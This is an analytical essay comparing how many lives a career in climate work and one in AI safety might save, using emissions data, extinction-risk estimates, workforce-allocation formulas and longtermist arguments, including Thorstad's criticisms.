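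The popular claim that AI could cut global emissions by 5–10% by 2030 has much weaker support. *Misinformation by Omission* (2025) traces it to a 2021 report by Boston Consulting Group, which gave no detailed calculation and relied on the firm's experience with clients. Stern and colleagues criticise such estimates because the companies producing them sell AI and don't fully disclose their methods.

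| Effect | Tonnes of CO₂ or equivalent a year | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| All data centres, 2024 | 180 million | Estimated from electricity use |
| AI data centres, 2024 | 20.4 million | Inventory of individual sites |
| AI data centres, 2030 | 48.3–68.7 million | Projection |
| All data centres, 2035 | About 350 million | Projection |
| Cuts from existing AI applications, 2035 | 1,400 million | Model that assumes wide adoption |
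| Cuts in power, food and transport, 2035 | 3,200–5,400 million | Model without rebound effects |

The estimates of harm for 2024 are based on electricity that data centres actually used, whereas the large savings are only modelled. Field trials could provide some of the missing evidence. Heatmap News' *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks* (2026), an opinion piece by a climate investor, cites one that Google ran over 17 weeks in 2024 on 2,400 transatlantic flights. But a successful trial wouldn't show how many airlines, factories or households would adopt a system without being paid or required to. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) reports that even the IEA's estimated savings are far smaller than the cuts needed to deal with climate change.

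### What faster growth would do

AI could have a larger effect on emissions by speeding up the whole economy. The IEA estimates that growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1–4% in 2035. That would cancel much or all of the 3% cut in final energy consumption that the agency thinks well-documented AI applications could achieve by then.

*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) looks further ahead by adding AI to DICE, the economic model that Bressler used. In one version, AI affects growth about as much as earlier computers did. In the other, it causes a new industrial revolution, and income per person is growing by 4.1% a year in 2100. If climate policy remains weak, AI adds 0.1°C of warming by 2100 in the first version and 0.8°C in the second. These figures already include AI's use in cutting emissions. For AI not to raise emissions overall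 in the second version, its applications would have to cut the carbon emitted per unit of output by about 90%.

Between Bressler's two warming paths, deaths by 2100 rise by about 44 million per degree. A rough linear conversion gives about 4 million more deaths for an extra 0.1°C and about 35 million for an extra 0.8°C. The second figure is probably too high, because people in a world that rich could afford much better protection from heat.

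The model's starting point is also pessimistic, with annual emissions of 61.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2100 without AI. Evans (2026), in *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification*, reports that emissions might have peaked in 2025 and that the IEA expects at least 2.4°C of warming this century. If clean power supplies most of the growth, AI will add much less warming than Ye and colleagues calculate.

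Their model also shows how AI could lower or raise the value of avoiding a tonne of emissions. The social cost of carbon is the economic damage caused by one more tonne. With modest growth, AI lowers the 2025 figure from $84 to $61 because it helps people adapt. With an industrial revolution and weak climate policy, AI raises the 2050 figure from $166 to $425. Part of that increase arises because DICE counts damage as a share of output, which is larger in a richer world. The number of deaths per tonne would therefore rise less. On Bressler's figures, a tonne causes about twice as many deaths on the 4.1°C path as on the 2.4°C path.

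Climate policy also protects the benefits of AI. The climate costs that AI causes offset between a fifth and a quarter of its economic gains under weak policy, but less than 4% under the carbon tax that Ye and colleagues calculate to be best. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy therefore has more reason to want a strong carbon price, even if they work on AI safety.

### Whether attention is a fixed quantity

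Stokes's complaint that AI was taking up everyone's attention assumes that attention is limited. The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that worry is limited too, so people who become more worried about one threat worry less about others. She called this the "finite pool of worry". Research on the 2008 recession seemed to support her idea, because some people became more doubtful that climate change was real or serious.

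The pandemic provided a stronger test. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (2021), surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Their answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. The average answer to the fourth, about the threat to themselves and their families, fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19. Yet the share of British tweets that mentioned climate fell from 0.145% to 0.064%.

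Evensen and colleagues considered whether school strikes, wildfires and other climate news between the surveys had hidden a fall in concern. They thought the pandemic should have had a much stronger effect, since it was so immediate and only about 3% of respondents had joined a school strike or had a family member who did. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023), by Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, including Weber herself, found the same pattern in the United States, Italy and China. As people worried more about COVID-19, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it.

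A study of Twitter from 2019 to 2021 reached the opposite conclusion. It found that climate tweets became less negative, and expressed less fear and anger, as COVID-19 cases and deaths rose (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The finite pool of worry*, 2022). But people who stop posting about climate change may still worry about it, and those who keep posting may differ from them. Surveys that follow the same people over time are better evidence of worry.

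None of these studies tested whether concern about AI displaces concern about climate change. The pandemic changed almost everyone's daily life at once, whereas AI may compete for attention less intensely but for longer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the closest evidence, an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi. People who read about existential risks from AI became more concerned about catastrophe without becoming less concerned about the harm AI does now. This is evidence against the idea that one concern simply distracts people from another, but both concerns were about AI, and the experiment did not examine what newspapers, governments or funders do.

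Stokes has a stronger argument about those institutions, because a newspaper has one front page and a parliament has limited time for debate. The two causes have competed less for money so far. Foundations more than doubled their climate giving between 2020 and 2024, while AI safety was also growing quickly. Some campaigns serve both causes. Residents who oppose a data centre because of its emissions or its effect on electricity prices may also slow AI development a little, which could give safety researchers more time. Working hours are harder to share, since a climate lawyer who takes a full-time job in AI safety moves all of theirs out of climate work.

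## The comparison worked through for people alive today

In this example, two people each start a ten-year career, one in climate work and one in AI safety. The estimates of deaths, risk and effectiveness are combined to compare how many lives each can expect to save, leaving out future generations. Every input is illustrative, because nobody knows what either career would achieve.

| Illustrative input | Climate career | AI safety career |
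|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 years | 10 years |
| What the career achieves | Averts 1 million tonnes of CO₂ | Lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million |
| What that is worth | One life per 4,434 tonnes | One millionth of 8.3 billion lives |
| Expected lives saved | 226 | 8,300 |

On these inputs the AI safety career saves about 37 times as many lives.

If a year's work costs $150,000, the climate career costs $1.5 million and averts emissions at $1.50 a tonne. That is close to Ackva's middle estimate for well-chosen advocacy, and much better than a typical climate job achieves. The comparison uses the death rate Bressler calculates for 4.1°C of warming. On his 2.4°C path, the climate career saves 107 lives, which raises the AI safety career's advantage to a factor of 77.

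Someone who removed a hundred-thousandth of a 10% risk, the figure Ord gives for AI, would reduce extinction risk by one in a million. If one more person has that effect in a field of 3,000 with logarithmic returns, doubling the workforce would remove about 2% of the AI risk.

Rethink Priorities' *Can Climate Change Be More Cost-Effective than the Best GHD Interventions?* (GHD is global health and development) offers a check on the climate figure. It estimates that donations to funds that back risky but promising climate projects save a life for about $10,000, at a median cost of about $2 a tonne. That is roughly one life per 5,000 tonnes, so a $1.5 million career would save about 150 people. The estimate includes deaths from air pollution, which Bressler leaves out, so adding them to his estimate would give more than 226 lives saved.

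### Which of these people are alive now

Neither total counts only people alive today. In Bressler's model, most of the deaths come towards the end of the century. Someone born in 2026 will be 74 in 2100, so some of the older people who die then are children now, but many of the victims have not been born. If half are unborn, the climate career saves 113 people alive today and the AI safety career's lead doubles. Cleaner air favours the climate career, because it saves lives as soon as a coal plant closes.

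The figure of 8,300 also assumes that extinction would happen while nearly everyone alive today is still living, which fits a forecast of catastrophe within a decade. If the danger came in the 2080s, most of today's adults would already have died of other causes, and the career might save half as many of the people alive now.

Counting years of life instead of lives favours AI safety. Heat mostly kills older people, whereas extinction would kill children and young adults as well. If people killed by heat lose 10 years of life on average and people killed in an extinction lose 40 (both figures are invented), AI safety's lead becomes four times as large.

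### When the climate career saves more

A sceptic might accept the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI and think that one career removes only a millionth of it. The AI safety career then saves

$$0.0038 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 8.3\text{ billion} \approx 32 \text{ lives},$$

and the climate career saves seven times as many. Compared with the optimistic inputs, the risk is 26 times lower and the share removed ten times lower.

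To find the reduction in risk at which the two careers tie, divide the lives the climate career saves by the number of people alive:

$$\frac{226}{8.3\text{ billion}} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{-8}.$$

An AI safety career therefore saves more lives if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about one in 37 million. No experiment could detect a change that small, so people have to judge whether a career would have a larger effect than that.

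The next table shows how many lives an AI safety career saves, depending on the level of risk and the share of that risk the career removes. The AI safety career comes out ahead in the comparison if it saves more than 226 lives.

| Chance of extinction from AI | Career removes 1 ten-millionth of the risk | 1 millionth | 1 hundred-thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 3 | 32 | 315 |
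| 3% (AI specialists) | 25 | 249 | 2,490 |
| 10% (Ord) | 83 | 830 | 8,300 |

The comparison also depends on how much of the risk one career removes. Someone who accepts a risk of 0.38% should still prefer AI safety if a career removes more than about seven millionths of it, but even at 10%, climate work is the better choice if a career removes only a ten-millionth. 80,000 Hours suggests that doubling the workforce on a slow-moving problem might solve 1% of it. In a field of 3,000 people, one more career would then remove about five millionths of the risk. That would save about 150 lives if the risk is 0.38%, somewhat fewer than the climate career, and about 1,200 if it is 3%.

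Other inputs can reverse the result as well. Each row below changes one of the optimistic inputs and leaves the rest alone.

| Input | Optimistic example | Value at which the careers tie | Do published estimates go past it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in extinction risk from one AI safety career | 1 in 1 million | 2.7 in 100 million | Yes, on sceptical views |
| Share of people an AI catastrophe kills | 100% | 2.7% | Only if nearly everyone survives |
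| Chance that AI safety work helps rather than does equal harm | 100% | 51% | Some critics think so, without giving numbers |
| Tonnes averted by one climate career | 1 million | 37 million | Only the most optimistic |
| Tonnes of CO₂ that cause one death | 4,434 | 120 | No |

The climate inputs have to change a great deal for the climate career to match the AI safety career. Averting 37 million tonnes for $1.5 million would cost about four cents a tonne, and only the optimistic end of Founders Pledge's 2018 estimate, at three cents, is lower. Pearce's upper figure of ten deaths per 1,000 tonnes of carbon is equivalent to one death per 367 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Even with that figure, the AI safety career is ahead by a factor of three.

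It is much easier to change the AI inputs enough that the climate career saves more lives. If AI systems took control but left nearly everyone alive, preventing it would save few lives, however bad the loss of control was in other ways. If the catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, the AI career would save 830 lives instead of 8,300, still more than the climate career.

Several moderate discounts together can do what none of them does alone. Suppose the newcomer is a third as productive as the optimistic example assumes, would be replaced by someone nearly as good, so that only 30% of the work is additional, and has a 70% chance of helping and a 30% chance of doing equal harm. The career then saves

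$$8{,}300 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.3 \times (0.7 - 0.3) \approx 330 \text{ lives}.$$

Halving the assumed risk as well would put climate work ahead, but a fair comparison applies the same discounts to the climate career. If climate workers are just as easy to replace, the discount for replaceability cancels out and AI safety stays clearly ahead.

Global health is a better option than climate work for a sceptic about AI who only wants to save lives. Rethink Priorities estimates that the best global health programmes save an adult's life for about $1,600 and a young child's for about $2,550. At those prices, $1.5 million would save roughly 590 to 940 people, two and a half to four times as many as the climate career. This compares donations with a career, though, and a climate lawyer may not find a comparable job in malaria prevention.

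### How many people should move

With logarithmic returns, a 37-fold advantage for the next worker shrinks as people change fields, so it does not mean that everyone should move.

Let *W* be the total number of people in the two fields, *N*ₐ the number in AI safety and *N*꜀ the number in climate work. Leaving out constants, the lives they save are

$$1.44\,(S_aT_a \ln N_a + S_cT_c \ln N_c), \qquad N_a + N_c = W,$$

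where *S* and *T* are each field's scale and tractability. If one more person would do more good in AI safety, somebody should move there, and if one more would do more good in climate work, somebody should move back. The best split is where the two are equal:

$$\frac{S_aT_a}{N_a} = \frac{S_cT_c}{N_c}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{N_a}{W} = \frac{S_aT_a}{S_aT_a + S_cT_c}.$$

Each field's share of the people should therefore be proportional to its scale times its tractability. Neglectedness affects how far the present workforce is from this split, but not the split itself.

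Suppose that 10,000 people work on AI safety and one million on climate change, and that the optimistic inputs describe the next person to join each field. Because an extra worker's value is proportional to *ST/N*, multiplying it by *N* gives a number proportional to *ST*. For AI safety that is 8,300 × 10,000, or 83 million, and for climate work 226 × 1,000,000, or 226 million. AI safety should then have

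$$\frac{83}{83 + 226} \approx 27\%$$

of the people, and the other 73% should stay in climate work. About 260,000 people would move and 740,000 would stay. After that, one more person would save about 306 lives in either field.

With the sceptical inputs, AI safety should have only 0.14% of the people, or about 1,400, so most of the 10,000 already there should move to climate work.

The headcounts matter as much as the lives saved per career, and a million climate workers is too many for this example. If one more career in so large a field saved 226 lives, doubling the field would save 157 million. That is nearly twice the 83 million deaths Bressler expects by 2100 on his hottest path, so the inputs cannot all be right. A million workers must include many whose jobs avert far less than a million tonnes. If an extra career in that workforce averted 100,000 tonnes, AI safety's best share would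 be 79%. If instead the climate field is the roughly 100,000 researchers and advocates that philanthropy could pay for, and AI safety has 3,000 people, AI safety's best share under the optimistic inputs is 52%.

The AI side also has a limit, since the chance of extinction can't fall below zero. In the million-person example, AI safety grows 27-fold, which on the same logarithmic curve lowers the chance of extinction by 3.3 percentage points. That is possible if the chance is 10%, but not if it is 3% or less. The 27% figure illustrates the method but is a poor guide to how many people should move.

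### Whether returns are logarithmic

The split depends on the shape of the curve far from the present workforce. Cotton-Barratt, in *Areas of endeavour*, gives a reason to expect a logarithmic curve. The argument applies to a field of many separate problems, whose difficulties range from a week's work to a century's, and in which hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones. If about as many problems take between one and ten years of work as take between ten and 100, finishing the second batch takes ten times the work and brings the same benefit. Each tenfold increase in effort then adds a fixed benefit, and each doubling adds a smaller fixed benefit.

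Cotton-Barratt's argument applies to the middle of a field's life. It breaks down near the beginning or end, or when one discovery matters far more than all the others. AI safety may fit both exceptions, since it is young and much of its value could come from a single method for giving AI systems the right goals. Cotton-Barratt also shows that returns can fall more slowly when people work on every problem at once. In one of his examples, doubling the effort from 1,000 units to 2,000 divides the value of the next unit by 1.4 instead of 2.

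Some work has no diminishing returns over a wide range. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of a huge pile of rubbish in a backyard, where clearing twice as much takes twice the resources. If climate work were like that, and every career averted a million tonnes however many people joined or left, people should keep moving until an extra AI safety worker saved only 226 lives, the same as a climate worker. In the million-person example, that happens at about 367,000 people, or 36% of the total. If neither field had diminishing returns, everyone should work in whichever one was better.

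The formula also treats people as interchangeable, so it doesn't show who should move. The people who would lose least by changing fields should move first, and the gain from each further move would fall faster than the formula implies.

### Rethink Priorities' models

Rethink Priorities has built the most detailed public models for comparing causes. Its 2023 cross-cause cost-effectiveness model covers global health, animal welfare and existential risk, but not climate change. Users supply a range of plausible values for each input, and the model calculates the results for 150,000 random combinations of those values, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. In some runs a project prevents a catastrophe, in a few it causes one, and in many it changes nothing.

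Rethink Priorities found that work on existential risk had the highest expected value in the long term, given inputs its researchers considered plausible. But when they allowed for a long future, the average could be positive in one set of 150,000 runs and negative in the next, and it stabilized only after billions of runs. A few very uncertain inputs, especially how long humanity lasts and how fast it spreads through space, determined most of the value. The model also draws each input independently, and the researchers warn that an overlooked connection between two inputs could reverse a ranking.

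A companion report from Rethink Priorities is closer to the calculation for people alive today. It examines what it calls the common-sense case for reducing existential risk, which counts only people living in the next 120 to 180 years and assumes no space colonies or digital minds. Rethink Priorities compared 12 scenarios for a $100 million project, measuring how many basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of risk each would remove per $1 billion. A project that removed more than 1.5 basis points per $1 billion did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides mosquito nets.

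At $1.5 million a career, the two worked examples convert into the same units:

| | Basis points of risk removed per $1 billion | Lives saved per AI safety career |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical inputs | 0.025 | 32 |
| Tie with the climate career | 0.18 | 226 |
| Most conservative Rethink Priorities scenario | About 0.2 | About 250 |
| Ten times as good as malaria nets | 1.5 | About 1,900 |
| Optimistic inputs | 6.7 | 8,300 |
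| Best scenario that Rethink Priorities considers possible | 7.2 | About 9,000 |

The scenarios Rethink Priorities considers possible therefore run from a near tie with the climate career to a lead of about 40 to one. The optimistic inputs give a result near the top of that range, and the sceptical inputs give one far below the bottom. This counts somewhat against the sceptical inputs. However, Rethink Priorities chose its scenarios partly based on what people in effective altruism considered plausible, and a sceptic would not expect those people to be right.

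The report also tested how aversion to achieving nothing or doing harm affects the results. In some scenarios, if a project had any effect, there was a 45% chance that it raised the risk instead of lowering it. Even slight aversion to doing harm made these projects look worse than doing nothing. Projects with only a 10% chance of backfiring remained worthwhile under small to moderate aversion. The choice of job within AI safety may therefore matter more to a cautious person than the choice between fields.

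In May 2026 the organisation launched a fund that uses a newer model to divide donations among causes. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* explains that the model allocates $2 million at a time to whichever funds score best, then lowers those funds' scores to reflect diminishing returns. This is a step-by-step version of the rule for splitting a workforce, and both spread resources because returns diminish.

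The fund also spreads money for a reason that the workforce formula leaves out. It combines several sets of moral and factual assumptions, and each influences where the money goes. Rethink Priorities argues that putting everything into one cause would require extreme confidence in a single set. One of its adjustments reduces the scores of other causes by the probability that a near-term AI catastrophe would wipe out their benefits.

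The model does not yet cover climate change, although Rethink Priorities hopes to add it. Small changes in how the model divides extinction risk among AI, pandemics and nuclear war can shift a large part of the money. The organisation's *Frequently asked questions* warns against reading the allocation as "we know the right split to the nearest percent", and this caution applies even more to the 27% in the worked example.

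### The argument from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Governments compare life-saving policies differently, by putting a monetary value on reducing people's risk of death and asking whether a policy's benefits exceed its costs. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this test to preventing catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people. They conclude that the United States should spend much more on preventing them, even if future generations do not matter.

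They start with Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade. On these estimates, an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years is about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Their proposed package of pandemic, nuclear and AI measures would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume that it would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, and value it as follows:

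1. A global catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

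About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so the package passes the cost-benefit test even if only their lives are counted. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs. With a higher value per life and a lower discount rate as well, the benefits would be more than 20 times the costs.

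The result depends heavily on how much the package lowers the risk. On the cautious values, the package fails if the reduction is less than about 0.06 percentage points. The evidence for a reduction of 0.1 points is a judgment that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of the ways the decade could go. The calculation also treats Ord's estimate of existential risk from AI as a risk of mass death, although his estimate includes outcomes that people survive.

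Their argument supports moving people out of climate work less strongly than it may seem to. Worldwide, cutting the chance of five billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points would save five million lives in expectation, at $80,000 each. With their preferred cut of 0.5 points, the cost is $16,000 per life, still more than the $10,000 that Rethink Priorities estimates for climate donations. However, most of the package's cost is for pandemic defences, and they put AI safety and governance at no more than $10 billion. If that part alone lowered the risk by 0.1 points, it would save lives for at most $2,000 each, but they do not estimate its effect separately.

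Cost-benefit analysis also supports much more spending on climate change. Counting deaths from heat and cold raised the social cost of carbon in Bressler's model from $37 to $258 a tonne, and changed the model's best policy from gradual cuts starting in 2050 to ending all emissions by 2050. A government that applied cost-benefit analysis consistently would spend more on both climate change and AI safety, and could recruit for them from the many jobs that do less good than work on either.

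## What changes when future generations are counted

Human extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent every later generation from existing. The comparison for people alive today left those generations out. Including them can multiply the value of preventing extinction by thousands or trillions, or leave it unchanged, depending on how long humanity would otherwise last and whether it is good to bring happy people into existence.

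### Strong longtermism

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. He thought the second would be many times worse, because humanity could recover from the first and might then flourish for a very long time.

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) use the same idea to argue for strong longtermism, the view that what matters most about people's actions today is their effect on the far future, meaning everything after the next hundred years or so. More exactly, they claim that in the most important decisions people now face, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They count career choice among these decisions. They give the example of a graduate choosing between development economics and AI safety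 research, and think AI safety is the better choice in expectation.

The table below uses three estimates of how many people will live in the future. Its last column shows the expected number of lives saved by a career that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. This number includes people who would never be born if humanity went extinct.

| Estimate | Expected future lives | One way to reach it | Lives saved by a one-in-a-million cut |
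|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 10¹⁴ | 10 billion lives a century on Earth for a million years | 100 million |
| Low | 10¹⁸ | A one-in-a-billion chance of filling the solar system | 1 trillion |
| Main | 10²⁴ | Small chances of settling the galaxy or creating digital minds | 10¹⁸ |

A million years is a typical lifespan for a mammal species. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper derives the restricted estimate instead from a 0.1% chance that humanity survives until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years. Even on this estimate, the career is worth 12,000 times the 8,300 lives it saves among people alive today. The larger estimates come almost entirely from small chances of enormous populations, which raises the problem of fanaticism.

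### Both careers gain, but not equally

Climate change also carries some risk of extinction, so counting future people raises the value of a climate career too. At the current rate, the world would emit roughly 3 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2100, and a career that averts a million tonnes averts one three-millionth of that. If the existential risk from climate change is 1 in 1,000, as Ord estimates, and falls in proportion to emissions, the career lowers the chance of extinction by one in three billion, which is worth about 33,000 lives on the restricted estimate.

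| | Climate career | AI safety career |
|---|---|---|
| Without the value of humanity's survival, optimistic AI inputs | 226 | 8,300 |
| With it, optimistic AI inputs | 33,000 | 100 million |
| Without it, sceptical AI inputs | 226 | 32 |
| With it, sceptical AI inputs | 33,000 | 380,000 |

With the optimistic inputs, counting future generations raises AI safety's lead over climate work from a factor of 37 to about 3,000. The lead would stay near 3,000 with 10¹⁸ or 10²⁴ future people, because a larger future multiplies the results for both causes equally. A sceptic who puts the risk from AI at 0.38% and thinks one career removes a millionth of that risk should prefer climate work if only living people count, but should favour AI safety by 11 to 1 once everyone who might ever live is included.

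Extinction risk from climate change probably rises faster than emissions, so averting the last million tonnes may reduce that risk by more than a proportional share. Even if the reduction were ten times the proportional share, AI safety would stay slightly ahead on the sceptical inputs.

Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI is deliberately cautious. They assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1%, and that $1 billion of careful spending would eliminate at least 1% of that risk. At that rate, a $1.5 million career saves about 125 living people, which is fewer than the climate career saves, but it also saves 1.5 million future people.

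They admit that no hard quantitative evidence supports the figures for AI. On their restricted estimate, further asteroid tracking and pandemic preparation both do less good per dollar than malaria nets, so the conclusion depends on AI, for which the evidence is weakest. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that doubts about the danger from AI may make climate change and global health relatively more attractive.

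Greaves and MacAskill are unsure whether their argument would hold if the world already spent 10% of its income on the long term. When they wrote, the only major foundation focused on AI risk spent less than $30 million a year on it. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney find that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, and they leave open whether a more expansive form is right.

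### The total view and person-affecting views

The figures for future people depend on the total view, according to which an outcome is better if it contains more total well-being. Adding a happy person therefore makes the world better, and preventing a trillion happy people from existing is a vast loss. The view also implies what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of people with excellent lives, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better.

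On person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. A couple who decide not to have a child have not harmed the child, because there is no child. Extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but the absence of later generations does not make it worse. Someone who holds such a view should value the AI safety career at 8,300 lives rather than 100 million.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that some AI catastrophes would leave a large population in existence. A misaligned AI might create vast numbers of conscious digital minds, or a dictator might use AI to make a brutal regime permanent. Safety work would then improve lives that somebody was going to live anyway, which most person-affecting views count as good. Southan (2022) describes this as a way to argue for strong longtermism without settling whether adding worthwhile lives is good.

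The reply works only for these outcomes. It gives no extra reason to prevent an AI from killing everyone and leaving nothing conscious behind, which is the outcome the one-in-a-million figure describes. It also requires a separate estimate of how much a safety worker today could improve lives under a regime that doesn't exist yet.

Discounting the future would undermine the argument as well. If well-being counts for 1% less with each year of delay, a life in 1,000 years counts about 1/21,000 as much as a life today. Almost all moral philosophers reject discounting lives merely because they come later, but economists are more divided. In one survey of specialists, 38% agreed that this discount rate should be zero.

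### The non-identity problem

Person-affecting views have trouble with climate change because climate policy changes who will exist. A carbon tax affects where people work, whom they meet and when they conceive children. A child conceived a month later would come from a different egg and sperm and so be a different person. After a few generations, hardly anyone alive would have been born without the tax.

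Suppose a woman in 2200 loses her home to a flood that lower emissions would have prevented. If her life is still worth living, the emissions have not made her worse off, because with lower emissions she would never have existed. It seems absurd to conclude that the emitters did not wrong people like her, yet it is hard to say whom they harmed. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

"Narrow" person-affecting views lead to the absurd conclusion because they compare outcomes only for people who exist in both. Greaves and MacAskill reject them for this reason. "Wide" person-affecting views match the people in one outcome with the people in the other, even if they are different individuals, and compare how well each group does. On these views, a hotter 2200 is worse than a cooler one, but extinction still deprives no unborn person of anything.

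| View | Climate career | AI safety career | AI safety's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow person-affecting | 113 | 8,300 | 73 |
| Wide person-affecting | 226 | 8,300 | 37 |
| Total, with 10¹⁴ future lives | 33,000 | 100 million | 3,000 |

The top row is based on the same assumption as before, that half of the people the climate career saves are not yet born. A narrow view excludes most of the future victims of warming, whom a wide view would count. So someone who rejects the total view because it favours speculative AI work does little to strengthen the case for climate work by adopting a narrow view.

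### Thorstad's criticisms

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts the total view for the sake of argument but disputes the calculations based on it. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he argues that people who think extinction is likely should value preventing it less, because humanity would probably die out from another cause soon afterwards.

He starts with a model from Ord in which every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the centuries to come is

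$$v\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-r)^i = v\,\frac{1-r}{r}.$$

If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth nearly a thousand. Lowering this century's risk by an amount *f* is worth *fv*/*r*. With 10 billion lives a century and a 20% risk, a one-in-a-million cut saves

$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 10^{10}}{0.2} = 50{,}000 \text{ lives},$$

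instead of 100 million. The same cut would save 5 million if the risk were 0.2%.

More generous assumptions raise the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. In *High risk, low reward*, even cutting the risk from 20% to 18% in every future century would be worth only about five ninths of the value of one century. Assuming that each century is more valuable than the last raises the figures, but a high risk then reduces them even more steeply. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) finds a related effect in an economic model of how societies behave, in which a greater danger of extinction makes people less patient and so weakens their incentive to prevent it. This could help explain why the world invests too little in preventing both climate change and AI risk.

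Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) adds that common estimates confuse the risk in one century with the risk over all time. If the risk is 20% a century, humanity has a 10.7% chance of surviving ten centuries. Cutting this century's risk to 19% raises that chance to only 10.9%, because the risk in each of the other nine centuries is still 20%.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom claimed that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives, assuming that 10¹⁶ people could live over the next billion years. But humanity would have to keep its risk below about two in a million in every century to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long. Achieving the tiny reduction Bostrom describes would require far more than people alive today could bring about.

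Estimates of the value of reducing one danger also go wrong when they ignore the others. Thorstad reworked a model in which pandemic preparation saves a year of life for between $31 and $1,600. If total existential risk is 20% a century, and the spending reduces the danger from pandemics only in this century, the cost rises to between $60,000 and $3.1 million.

Thorstad's remaining criticism concerns population. The Earth could support ten billion lives a century, but birth rates are falling almost everywhere. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that, if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. A one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk would then save at most 30,000 future lives. In a shrinking population, the number of future lives lost to wars and famines could also be within a factor of 10 or 100 of the number lost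 to extinction. That strengthens the case for preventing climate disasters that kill young people, but less so for preventing deaths from heat, which mostly kills people past childbearing age.

Most of this weakens the longtermist argument but doesn't put climate work ahead. On the optimistic inputs, if the risk stays at 20% a century, the AI safety career saves 50,000 lives and the climate career saves about 240, so AI safety still saves about 200 times as many. Thorstad says his argument does little to challenge work that is worthwhile for the sake of people alive today.

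### The time of perils

Thorstad thinks longtermists who believe current risk is high can best defend the importance of reducing it by appealing to the "time of perils" hypothesis. On this view, humanity is in an unusually dangerous period, and the risk will fall sharply if it survives. He compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should make almost any effort to stay alive. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and should enjoy the time they have.

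The table converts his results into lives saved by a one-in-a-million cut in this century's risk, with 10 billion lives a century.

| Risk per century | Lives saved |
|---|---|
| 20% forever | 50,000 |
| 20% for 50 centuries, then 0.1% | 50,000 |
| 20% for 10 centuries, then 0.1% | 1.4 million |
| 20% for 2 centuries, then 0.1% | 8 million |
| 20% for 2 centuries, then 0.01% | 80 million |

The value is therefore very high only if the danger passes quickly and the later risk is very low. Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting this:

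- Humanity may grow wiser, as the astronomer Carl Sagan and Ord hope. Thorstad replies that they don't explain how this would reduce the risk so far or so fast.
- Richer societies may spend more on safety, as Leopold Aschenbrenner argues. But in his economic model consumption causes the danger, which fits climate change better than AI or engineered diseases.
- People may settle other planets. This would protect humanity from asteroids, but an AI able to take over the Earth could probably reach Mars.

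Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself could end the danger because it raises too many questions for one paper, but it is the most important possibility for this comparison. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, says that the danger from AI may come from a single transition. Nuclear weapons threaten humanity for as long as they exist, but if people survive the arrival of superintelligent AI, the danger from it may not return. A well-behaved AI might also control the other risks. The post gives a 5–10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, which its author calls a subjective judgment.

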